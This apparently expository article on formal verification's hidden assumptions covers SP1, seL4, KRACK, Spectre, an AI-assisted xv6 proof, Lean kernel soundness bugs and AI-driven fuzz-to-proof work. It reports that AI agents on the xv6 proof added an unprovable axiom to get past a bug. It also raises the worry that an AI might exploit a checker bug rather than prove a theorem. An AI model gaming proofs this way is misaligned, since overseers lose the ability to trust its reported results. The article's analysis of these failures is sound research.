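The RISC-V certification tests, a standard suite that compares a processor's results with those of the official model, revealed the fault. Version 6.0.2 of SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests. One failure involved an instruction that SP1 had never implemented, and the other involved JALR, which Succinct fixed in version 6.1.0.

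Proving the hypothesis would not have exposed the fault. A comment in the Lean code notes that the condition follows from the equations in a newer version of SP1, which makes sense, because the circuit rejects every other sum. The theorem would then have had one hypothesis fewer and the fault would still have been there. The theorem covers only one of two directions:

- Soundness: if the equations accept a step, RISC-V allows it.
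- Completeness: if RISC-V allows a step, the equations accept it.

SP1's fault was a failure of completeness, and the project had set out to prove only soundness. The fault could not make SP1 certify a false result, but Gunton warns that somebody might use it to stop a service that depends on the certificates. Compilers almost never produce such jumps, so the practical effect was probably small.

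A proof can also rely on an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone who applies a theorem has to show that its hypotheses hold, but nobody has to show that an axiom does. If an axiom is false, every theorem that depends on it may be false too. The SP1 proofs used four axioms. Two of them state that a certain memory check always succeeds. The researchers believed this but could not prove it because Lean exceeded its computing limit on a loop. Another states that SP1's optional memory protection is switched off. With the protection switched on, the equations no longer force each instruction to come from the loaded program, so theorems that depend on this axiom guarantee nothing to anyone who uses that option.

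Gunton recommends having outsiders review the claims of a verification result before announcing it. After the JALR discovery, a colleague used a language model to list the goal and assumptions of every theorem. One theorem was vacuous because a copying error had given it two contradictory hypotheses, and others were unfinished, missing or about the wrong operation. Only 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

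### What seL4 assumes

The developers of seL4 publish their assumptions for anyone to read. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a small operating-system core that separates the programs running on it. They proved that its C code meets an abstract specification and, on some processors, extended the proof to the compiled machine code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these conditions:

- *Assembly code.* About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
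- *Hardware.* The machine works as the model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its permitted conditions, such as temperature.
- *Caches and address translation.* The kernel manages the processor's fast temporary memories correctly, so that they do not affect its behaviour.
- *Boot code.* About 1,200 lines load the kernel and bring it into a correct initial state.
- *Virtual memory.* The developers have found all the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. They proved that the kernel meets the conditions they listed, but Isabelle, their proof assistant, did not force them to make the list complete.
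- *Direct memory access.* No device writes to memory behind the processor's back, or else its driver is verified.
- *Side channels.* For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every route by which information can travel.

seL4's C code can be correct even when one of the proof's assumptions fails. Many disk controllers and network cards, for example, can write to memory directly. If a faulty driver gives a device the wrong address, the device can overwrite the kernel. The proof covers what the processor does, so it remains valid, but the machine no longer fits the proof's model.

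The last condition is known to be false. The developers say their model omits some information channels, and that the confidentiality proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. They also assume that logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, and they consider errors in proof checkers much less likely than a failure of the other conditions.

Publishing such a list of assumptions lets reviewers concentrate on a few hundred lines of assembly and some rules about devices instead of the whole kernel, and lets researchers work on removing the assumptions one by one. The original paper, *seL4*, had to assume that the compiler was correct. The developers now check the compiler's output automatically on supported processors, so a compiler bug can no longer silently invalidate the proof there.

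### A proved handshake and a reset counter

The security protocol WPA2 protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This *handshake* confirms that both sides know the password and gives them a fresh key for encrypting traffic. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) explains that people trusted WPA2 because researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that the encryption protocol is secure, and because nobody had found an attack other than password guessing in over a decade. Vanhoef broke WPA2 with an attack called KRACK.

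The attack uses the third message. After receiving it, the phone installs the key and starts numbering its encrypted packets. Radio links lose messages, so the access point resends the third message if it gets no reply. According to Vanhoef's white paper *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, an attacker can collect these repeated messages and replay them. Each time, the phone reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter.

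The encryption depends on never using the same packet number twice with the same key. In the common mode, the key and the packet number together produce a stream of bits K, and the phone sends P ⊕ K, where P is the message and ⊕ flips each bit of P wherever K has a 1. If two messages P₁ and P₂ share a stream, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted versions:

(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The stream cancels out. If the eavesdropper can guess P₁, perhaps because it is a standard greeting from a web server, P₂ follows immediately.

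Both proofs still hold despite KRACK. The attacker never learns the key, as the handshake proof guarantees. The encryption proof assumes that packet numbers do not repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake maintains this condition when messages arrive more than once.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented a model that includes the missing part, the first detailed enough to show KRACK. The model covers the handshake, the encryption and their interactions, and it lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. The paper uses it to prove that suitable countermeasures keep the keys secret. But the model assumed that the shared secret could not be guessed, and a password often can be. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) describes a version without that assumption, which showed an attack that the earlier analysis had missed. In this attack, an eavesdropper obtains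 an identifier derived from the password and tests guesses against it.

*What a Mesh* (2026) describes two models of the successor protocol, WPA3. One covers the messages between devices, and the other covers what happens inside each device. Results from one model helped to improve the other, and the analysis found previously unrecognised weaknesses in the standard.

### Spectre and leakage contracts

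Spectre, which became public in January 2018, broke an assumption about processors. Consider a program that checks a position i before using it:

```
if i < length(a):
    x = a[i]
    y = b[x]
```

In the usual model of a processor, the program never reads past the end of a, and a proof of memory safety would confirm this. But a modern processor may predict the result of the check and carry on before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards x and y. By then it may have read a secret beyond the end of a and used it as a position in b. The entry it read from b stays in the *cache*, a small, fast memory close to the processor. An attacker can then work out the secret by measuring which part of b is quick to read.

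Cryptographers had long protected their programs with *constant-time* programming, in which no secret affects a branch, a memory address or any instruction whose duration varies. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) explains that Spectre and the related Meltdown attack undermined this protection, because processors also leave traces of instructions they start and then discard. Even the simpler assumptions can fail. The verified cryptographic library HACL* assumes that integer multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on some ARM and older Intel-type processors.

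Their remedy is a *leakage contract*, a precise list of the events that may influence a program's timing. Write O_program for the sequence of listed events when a program runs, and O_chip for what an observer can measure at each clock cycle. With public data p and secrets s and s′, a simple version of the requirement is:

If O_program(p, s) = O_program(p, s′) for all s and s′, then O_chip(p, s) = O_chip(p, s′) for all s and s′.

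The program's author has to satisfy the first half of the implication by keeping secrets out of the listed events. The chip's designer has to prove the whole implication, which means that the hardware adds no leaks of its own. The implication is again a form of non-interference, a property of pairs of runs, but the observer now sees the time of every event as well as the printed output.

Lau and colleagues proved the full version, which also allows for interrupts, for a small processor that predicts branches. They then combined it with a proof about an encryption program, so that a single theorem covers both the program and the chip. The processor runs one thread and has a small instruction set. The model excludes power consumption and physical tampering. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) contributed to a proof that the seL4 kernel can block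 timing leaks between programs.

### Moving the boundary

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, October 2026) presents a proof that covers much of what seL4's developers assume. The proof verifies xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and is written in the proof assistant Rocq. The project took 102 days. AI agents wrote most of the proof, while the two researchers designed its structure and gave the agents more than 6,000 instructions.

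The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it. Those bytes run on the official RISC-V model, which is written in a language called Sail. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, devices and power failures to the RISC-V model.

| | seL4's published assumptions | xv6 proof |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly and boot code | Assumed correct | Proved |
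| Compiler | Output checked on some processors | Not needed, since the proof covers the bytes |
| Address translation | Partly assumed | Proved against the hardware model |
| Devices that write to memory | Assumed absent or harmless | Disk controller modelled, its driver proved |
| Timing leaks | Outside the model | No proof about leaks of any kind |
| Hardware matches the model | Assumed | Assumed, with tests |

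The main theorem describes what can appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, no matter how the processor cores' instructions interleave or when the power fails. This is a safety property, so a system that never printed anything would also satisfy it.

The work exposed eleven bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program grep. At least two of the kernel bugs were in code that worked on QEMU, the emulator that xv6 targets, but could fail on real hardware. QEMU starts with the processor set to update certain bits in the page table, which translates addresses, whereas the RISC-V standard leaves this to the kernel by default. The xv6 kernel did not handle that case. It also failed to clear old instructions from the processor's instruction cache before running a new program. QEMU always fetches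 the latest instructions, but a real RISC-V board kept executing the old ones.

The agents sometimes tried to get past a bug by adding an assumption that ruled it out. One agent added a new axiom while trying to prove that a function for allocating files on disk was correct. An automatic report of every axiom behind the main theorem revealed the addition, and the researchers later found that the axiom was unprovable because another function had a bug. A crash-safety theorem also guaranteed nothing for a time, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk.

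The proof also revealed a bug in the official Sail model of the hardware. Suppose one core deletes an entry in the page table to free some memory, while another core is about to mark the same entry as used. In the model, the second core wrote the old entry back without checking whether it was still valid, which restored the deleted entry. The researchers could not prove that the page table stays correct, because this bug made the claim false in the model. The model's developers agreed that it was a bug. Translating the proof to Lean later uncovered another error, in the tool that converts the Sail model into Lean.

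If a model allows behaviour that the real machine does not have, the proof may fail and somebody will investigate. But if the model leaves out behaviour that the machine does have, the proof becomes easier and nobody notices the error. The overflow in binary search was missed in this way, because the model left out integer wraparound.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore also tested the model. They wrote 77 short machine-code tests and ran them on QEMU, and ran many of them on a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor too. For each result, they tried to prove that the model could also produce it. This revealed 35 discrepancies. The most serious was in their model of the disk, which carried out requests in order, while QEMU's disk could reorder them. They changed the model and repaired the proof. Some differences remain. For example, the Sail model specifies exactly how the processor stores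 recent address translations, and QEMU behaves differently.

The console theorem still depends on a large trusted base: about 4,600 lines of definitions for devices, memory and permitted output, plus about 21,000 lines of Sail model in Rocq. This base is several times the length of the kernel. But the Sail model describes a standard that many projects use, so other teams can find its errors, and one correction helps all of them.

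### Assumptions between components

Few teams can verify a whole system in one piece. In *assume-guarantee* reasoning, they prove each component separately under assumptions about its neighbours, then show that the neighbours satisfy those assumptions. For example, binary search assumes a sorted array, and a sorting function guarantees one. If the caller sorts the array first and nothing changes it before the search, the two proofs combine into a proof about the whole program that doesn't assume the original array is sorted.

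Reasoning of this kind needs care when two components depend on each other. Suppose A and B exchange numbers, and each guarantees that it will send only even numbers as long as it has received only even numbers. Neither can be the first to send an odd number, so by induction all the numbers are even. This works because a violation of a safety property has to happen at some first moment, and until then both components have met their guarantees. The same argument fails for liveness, because if each component guarantees that it will eventually send something provided the other sends something, both can wait forever without violating either guarantee.

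The xv6 proof uses assume-guarantee reasoning. The theorem for each function assumes the specifications of the functions it calls, and a separate *link file* replaces each assumption with a proof. If two parts of the proof rely on different versions of a specification, Rocq rejects the combination.

One kernel bug appeared only when the researchers joined two finished proofs. In xv6, the code that prints kernel messages and the code that prints program output share a small buffer in the serial port. Each checks that the buffer has room and then adds a character, which was correct on the assumption that nothing else used the buffer. When both ran together, they could both see the last free place and fill it. The combined proof failed because each part required exclusive ownership of the buffer, so the researchers added a lock that both parts must hold. The two proofs about WPA2 had a similar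 gap, but nobody had tried to join them before 2017.

A component can also rely on guarantees from the system below it. Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, verified a gate that decides which network requests to allow, and ran it on seL4. The gate's proof assumes that other programs cannot alter its memory, which seL4's isolation ensures. A bug in the unverified login program that runs next to the gate could give a user the wrong role, but could not corrupt the gate. The paper lists nine assumptions for the gate itself and three for its isolation on seL4. Anyone who relies on seL4's proof also depends on that proof's assumptions, including those about hardware and devices. An unverified layer below provides no such guarantee. For example, the verified compression program lean-zip was found to have a bug in its runtime.

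### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, that no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform. His target was a claim such as the one Hoare had made in 1969, that once a program, its compiler and the hardware had been verified, only the reliability of the electronics would limit people's confidence in the results. The core of the argument has three premises:

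1. A mathematical proof establishes facts about abstract objects, such as algorithms and idealised machines.
2. A running program is a physical process in a particular machine.
3. Only observation can show whether a physical machine behaves like an idealised one, and observation can always mislead.

It follows that no proof by itself guarantees what a running program will do.

The argument is valid, and its premises are hard to dispute. People who verify systems largely accept them. The seL4 developers write that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that their proof does not apply if a cosmic ray changes the machine's memory. Premise 2 holds even for a machine with a verified design, because a factory can produce a defective copy.

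But the conclusion rules out only an unconditional guarantee, and a verification result is conditional. Fetzer's third premise concerns whether the conditions hold, which is a separate question that engineers can investigate by experiment. If the proof is correct, the program can violate its specification only if the machine departs from the model or an assumption fails. So

P(the program meets its specification) ≥ P(the machine fits the model and the assumptions hold).

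An engineer who is 99.9% confident of the right-hand side should be at least that confident of the left, and can be more confident because many departures are harmless. For example, the first xv6 device model handled interrupt priorities incorrectly, but xv6 does not use them.

A conditional guarantee is useful if its conditions can be checked without seeing whether the program works. Any program works "provided nothing goes wrong", but that condition can't be checked separately. Most of seL4's conditions are much more specific. An engineer can review 340 lines of assembly or disconnect a device without knowing anything about the rest of the kernel. The hypothesis in the JALR theorem was specific too, and comparing it with the RISC-V standard was enough to show which jumps it left out.

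A single set of experiments can also test a model for many programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested the disk and the memory, so their results are useful for any program that runs on that machine. Kolozyan and colleagues describe how the developers of Jolt, another zkVM, compared a handwritten model with the real code. The developers tried every input for tables of up to 2^16 entries and random inputs for larger ones. Engineers can also make the hardware match its model more often. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* mentions memory that corrects its own errors and spacecraft that repeat calculations on several computers and compare the results.

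Fetzer's third premise is strongest when there is an attacker, who can search for a rare departure from the model just as easily as for a rare failing input. Spectre exploited such a departure in processors that had run ordinary programs correctly for years. A high probability that hardware fits its model in normal use is therefore weak evidence of security. Engineers can at least test a processor against a written standard, but there is no such standard for a model of how people will react to an AI system.

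## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

Every verification result also depends on the program that checked the proof. If that program accepts an invalid proof, the theorem can be false even when the specification, the model and the assumptions are all correct. Proof assistants are large programs and have bugs, so their designers try to make proof checking depend on as little of the code as possible.

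### How a kernel works

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. To show that 8,051 is not a prime number, somebody has to find two factors, but anyone who can multiply can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a buggy program.

Lean handles proofs the same way. A person or an AI system writes a proof in a convenient language, leaving out many small steps. A large part of Lean called the *elaborator* fills them in and produces a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument. The *kernel*, a much smaller program, then checks every step against the rules of Lean's logic. If the author or the elaborator makes a mistake, the record contains a wrong step and the kernel rejects it. Mathematicians can therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust, provided the kernel is correct and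 the theorem means what they think it means.

Rocq also works with proof terms. Robin Milner's older design does without them. Milner created the programming language ML for writing proof assistants, and used one of its features, the *abstract type*, to protect the rules of logic. In outline:

```
type theorem                                   // contents hidden
assume       : formula -> theorem              // "A follows from A"
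modus_ponens : theorem -> theorem -> theorem   // from "A implies B" and A, get B
```

Code outside the kernel can't access the internals of the type `theorem`, so it can make a theorem only by calling these functions. ML's type checker rejects any program that tries to make one another way. A program may use any method to search for a proof, but any theorem it produces must have come from the rules. Isabelle and HOL Light follow this design. Their users have to trust the ML compiler as well as the rules, and a second checker can't recheck the proof because the program normally keeps no record of the steps. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that such records are unnecessary and use a lot of memory.

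Verifiers such as Dafny have no kernel. They rely on an SMT solver, and if the solver wrongly returns "unsatisfiable", the verifier accepts a false claim. Users therefore have to trust the whole solver, including all its optimizations.

A solver can reduce this trust by returning a *certificate* with its answer. The earlier query about binary search asked, in its first case, for whole numbers with mid < lo. That case comes down to three conditions:

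mid + 1 ≤ lo

lo + hi ≤ 2 × mid + 1

lo ≤ hi

If we double the first line and add the other two, all the variables cancel and 2 ≤ 1 remains. The certificate consists of the multipliers 2, 1 and 1. A short program can do the addition and confirm the contradiction, regardless of how the solver found them. Certificates for real queries are far longer. They also don't cover Dafny's translation of the program into formulas, which users still have to trust.

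### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, people working with AI systems found two ways to get invalid proofs past Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin discovered the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), an attacker could exploit this bug only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that may be intended to deceive.

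The second bug did affect Comparator. It was found through the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a procedure that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's standard false statement. Anything follows from a false statement, so the argument had nothing to do with Collatz. The developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. Leonardo de Moura,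 who created Lean, describes the incident in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

The bug was in how the kernel handled new data types. A Lean user can define a tree as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. This definition is *nested* because the new type appears inside another type, the list. The kernel rewrites the definition, replacing "list of trees" with a special-purpose type, and checks the rewritten version. Now suppose the outer type is instead a box that has contents and a tag, and nothing stored in the box depends on the tag. The rewritten version left out the tag, so the kernel never checked it. A tag that broke the rules of Lean's logic could get through, and Kumar's proof used one to derive a contradiction. Lean's elaborator does check the tag, so the exploit needed a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel.

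Some users suggested restricting such programs. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering memory. The kernel therefore has to reject a bad definition on its own.

The nanoda checker did examine the tag, but it had an unrelated bug. A Lean expression can extract a field from a record, such as the first number in a pair, and it includes the name of the record's expected type. Older versions of nanoda didn't check that this name matched the record. Kumar's proof put an expression with a mismatched name in a place the official kernel did not check, and nanoda accepted it. Bailey's project had fixed the bug a week before Gopinathan's report, after Jeremy Chen reported it, but the Collatz proof was accepted by a week-old version without the fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't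 rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), an advisory to a security mailing list, contains a proof that 0 = 1 that uses no axioms. Brossard concluded that independent checking had not been enough. De Moura argued instead that it works as long as users keep both checkers up to date, because the exploit needed two different bugs. De Moura is probably right about accidental errors, since a mistake that gets past one checker would rarely get past a second. An attacker, however, can look for a bug in each checker and build one proof that exploits both, as Kumar did.

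Brossard advised organisations that rely on Lean for security to recheck their old proofs with the repaired kernel. Installing the update protects only against new false proofs. He also wrote that the fix was not yet in a stable release, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) had announced a stable release with the fix five days earlier.

### More bugs in August

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used the company's AI models to search the kernel for further mistakes. He soon found several, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes three more ways to prove `False` that he had reported by 21 August.

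The subtlest involved the test that the kernel often has to run to check whether two expressions are equal. This test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions. To save time, the kernel stored its successful tests and combined them. Once it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it treated a as equal to c, although the test might have failed if it had compared a and c first. The results therefore depended on the order of the tests. An OpenAI agent exploited this to make the kernel generate two contradictory rules for one data type.

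The next bug involved extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so if data could be extracted from them, a proof containing 0 and another containing 1 would show that 0 = 1. The kernel has a safeguard against this, but skipped it when it couldn't determine whether something was a statement. The last of the three was a counter overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside every Lean program.

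| Route to a false theorem | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked tag in a nested type | Yes, in a week-old version, through a separate bug |
| Stored equality tests | No |
| Data extracted from a proof | Yes |
| Counter overflow in the runtime | No, since nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime |

Bailey wrote nanoda separately, but it still accepted two of the four. Checkers that share a design are even less independent. Mario Carneiro's Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the bug with the tag because he had ported that part from the official kernel.

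All four exploits need deliberately constructed input, so people who check only proofs they wrote themselves were at little risk. With AI-written proofs, the worry is that a system under pressure to produce a proof might find and exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in a blog post that he has not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to (Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*).

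### Paulson's criticism

Paulson's post on Machine Logic appeared on 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. The August results weaken that claim, because nanoda rejected both exploits of the equality bug. But Selsam had already found the bug by then, so nanoda's rejections did not reveal it.

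Paulson's main complaint is that the kernels of Lean and Rocq contain too much. Both have built-in rules for data types and recursive functions. He prefers to assume a few basic principles and derive the rest. For example, in set theory we can define the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. The set's existence follows from the basic principles, so no special rule is needed. Isabelle/HOL similarly constructs its data types and recursive functions outside the kernel. The kernel still checks each step, so a bug in the construction code leads to a failed proof.

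The record largely supports Paulson. Kumar's exploit and both exploits of the equality bug used Lean's built-in data types, and Paulson adds that several bugs in Rocq came from its built-in treatment of recursive functions. But a smaller kernel would not have prevented the runtime overflow, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. Lean's developers have begun to simplify its logic, partly to make independent checkers easier to write.

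### Kernels with proofs of their own

The more ambitious response was to verify a checker. Carneiro had been working on this for years with lean4lean, but his proof had not yet covered the faulty treatment of data types. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

Breitner wanted something sooner, so on 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each step of a Lean proof in a simpler system based on set theory. After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but justifying each step made it too slow, and he gave up that approach. The next checker, con-leche, doesn't need to justify each step because it comes with a single proof about the checker itself. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

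The proof gives every Lean type a meaning as a set, and every expression of that type a meaning as a member of the set. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and its proofs are its members. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so an accepted proof of it would have to be a member of a set that has none. The result is conditional:

If the set theory used in the proof is consistent, con-leche's algorithm never accepts a proof of False.

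Although con-leche is verified, it executes only about 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel to check all of Mathlib, and it finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Since Lean 4.35.0, users can check a project with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron through a single command (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, October 2026).

Breitner produced con-ron by having AI translate con-leche into Rust. He then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the Rust program follows con-leche's algorithm. Lean's compiler and runtime could still contain a bug that makes con-leche accept a false proof, but Rust's are unlikely to contain the same one.

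### What users still have to trust

Checking con-leche's proof with the official Lean kernel is less circular than it seems, because con-leche could accept a false theorem only if it had a fault and the kernel had accepted a wrong proof that no such fault exists. This is unlikely to happen by accident, since the known kernel bugs need specially constructed input.

The compiler, runtime and processor also remain in the trusted base, as does any number library the checker uses. Lean uses GMP for very large whole numbers, and old versions of GMP had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026). Running different checkers on different machines protects against most such faults.

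Users can also enlarge the trusted base. Lean has an option, `native_decide`, that accepts the result of running compiled code as part of a proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used it to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Under Lean's definition, asking for a piece of text at an enormous position returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results showed that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The proof relied on an extra axiom that the compiled result was right, not on a bug in the kernel. Users can see that axiom by having Lean list the ones a theorem uses.

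The assumption about set theory is different because no amount of engineering can remove it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can list. If somebody proved in Lean, without further assumptions, that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a proof of `False`, they would have proved in Lean that Lean's own logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, such a proof exists only if the logic is inconsistent, in which case it can prove any statement, including its own consistency.

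The proof about con-leche therefore has to assume something from outside Lean's logic. A mathematician could prove the set theory consistent in a stronger theory, but would then have to trust the stronger theory. In practice this is a small worry compared with software bugs. In a single summer, people found at least five ways to prove a false statement in Lean. Mathematicians have used set theory for more than a century without finding a contradiction in its modern axioms, though con-leche needs some further axioms about very large sets.

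### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a more general case against relying on formal proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only as colleagues read its proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result in their own work, where a mistake is likely to show up. Proofs about programs never receive this scrutiny, because they are so long and tedious that hardly anyone will read them. In their view, a mechanical verifier would not help much, because a programmer who gets back thousands of lines of proof and the word "verified" still doesn't know how dependable the program is.

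The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is a severe test of this argument. Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take 197 days to read at one line a second without a break. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that it came with a four-page note but no paper. The day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and looked forward to work that would explain its ideas.

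*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two checkers accepted the proof within hours of the release. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean returned no result because they didn't support one data type in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche. The checkers read a plain record of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not influence.

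De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people would not read such proofs, but wrong that a proof needs readers to be believable. For the Riemann proof, people scrutinised the statement, which was already part of Mathlib, and the checkers, of which Breitner counts 36 in a public collection. A bug in a checker matters to everyone who uses Lean, so many people have a reason to look for one, and each fix makes every later proof safer. Mathematical papers without machine checking don't have this protection. According to Xena, a sign error has already led to the retraction of three of the papers that OpenAI released in October, none of which had Lean code.

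Their argument is stronger for ordinary software. Experts were bound to examine the Collatz claim, and they still took three days to find the bug. They might never examine a false theorem about one company's payment system. The system's specification may also have only a handful of readers, whereas number theorists and Lean experts had carefully vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

The size of proofs is also starting to limit who can repeat a check. Xena reports that compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed for lack of memory until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The fastest check of the Riemann proof needs about 50 gigabytes. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external checkers does not scale that far. He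 wants checkers that examine only what has changed since the last run.

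## Fuzz tests turned into proofs about all inputs

Few software projects have a formal specification, but many open-source libraries have fuzz tests. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem showed how to turn these tests into theorems and have Claude prove them. Their system, OSS-Verify, produced the security proofs mentioned earlier for 123 libraries.

### From a test to a theorem

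A fuzzer generates bytes, but a library offers functions, so a developer writes a small program that feeds the bytes to the library through fixed calls. This program is a *fuzz harness*. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such harnesses continuously for open-source software. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, use the example of a library that opens a piece of data, reads from it and closes it again. In outline, its harness is:

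```
fuzz_test(input):
    h = open(input)
    if h exists:
        read(h, buffer, 64)     // ask for up to 64 bytes
        close(h)
```

Here h is a *handle*, the library's record of the open data and of how far the caller has read. A fuzzer looks for inputs that crash this test, while OSS-Verify requires a proof that no input crashes it.

The pipeline first compiles the library and the harness into a single RISC-V program. It links the program *statically*, which means the file contains all the library code the program needs. The program's behaviour then depends only on its machine code, the processor and the operating system.

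The compiler also adds two sets of checks that fuzzing projects already use. AddressSanitizer stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer stops it at operations that the C standard leaves undefined, such as overflow when adding two signed integers. Without these checks, a stray read might not crash the program, so a proof that the program never crashes would not rule out stray reads.

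AddressSanitizer detects out-of-bounds accesses by surrounding each object with a strip of forbidden memory, so it can miss an access that jumps over the strip into another object. A proof that no check ever fails therefore guarantees slightly less than memory safety as defined earlier.

Next, the pipeline combines the program with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and automatically generates the entire statement to prove. Claude then looks for a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. If Claude finds a real bug instead, it patches the library, the pipeline generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that one.

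Written out, with B for the compiled program, the theorem is:

B ends normally on every input shorter than 64 MB, with no memory-safety violation or failed assertion, under every memory layout and operating-system response that the model allows.

The number of such inputs is finite, but it has more than 150 million digits. Because B has to end, the theorem also rules out inputs that would make the library loop forever. The Linux model covers only single-threaded programs, so the theorem gives no information about data races or deadlocks.

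Some harnesses also check results. A harness for a compression library may compress its input, decompress the result and assert that it has the original back. Proving that this harness never fails proves

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every x below the size limit. That is a strong guarantee against losing data, but a "compression" function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it too.

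According to Lim and colleagues, users have to trust the harness, the theorem's wording, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and Rocq, along with the compiler and computer it depends on. Rocq has to be trusted because proof checkers can have bugs, as Lean's kernel did.

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

Attempts to prove these theorems exposed hundreds of bugs in libraries that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. Anthropic reports that some had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions logic errors and buffer overflows, including one in the XML parser libexpat that received an official vulnerability number. The total does not show how many of the bugs an attacker could exploit.

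Some of them appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. A made-up parser shows how that can happen. Suppose it reserves 100 bytes of memory for each record in a file, a record can be as short as one byte, and the parser calculates the total in 32 bits. A file with 43 million records needs 4,300,000,000 bytes, but the calculation wraps round:

4,300,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = 5,032,704

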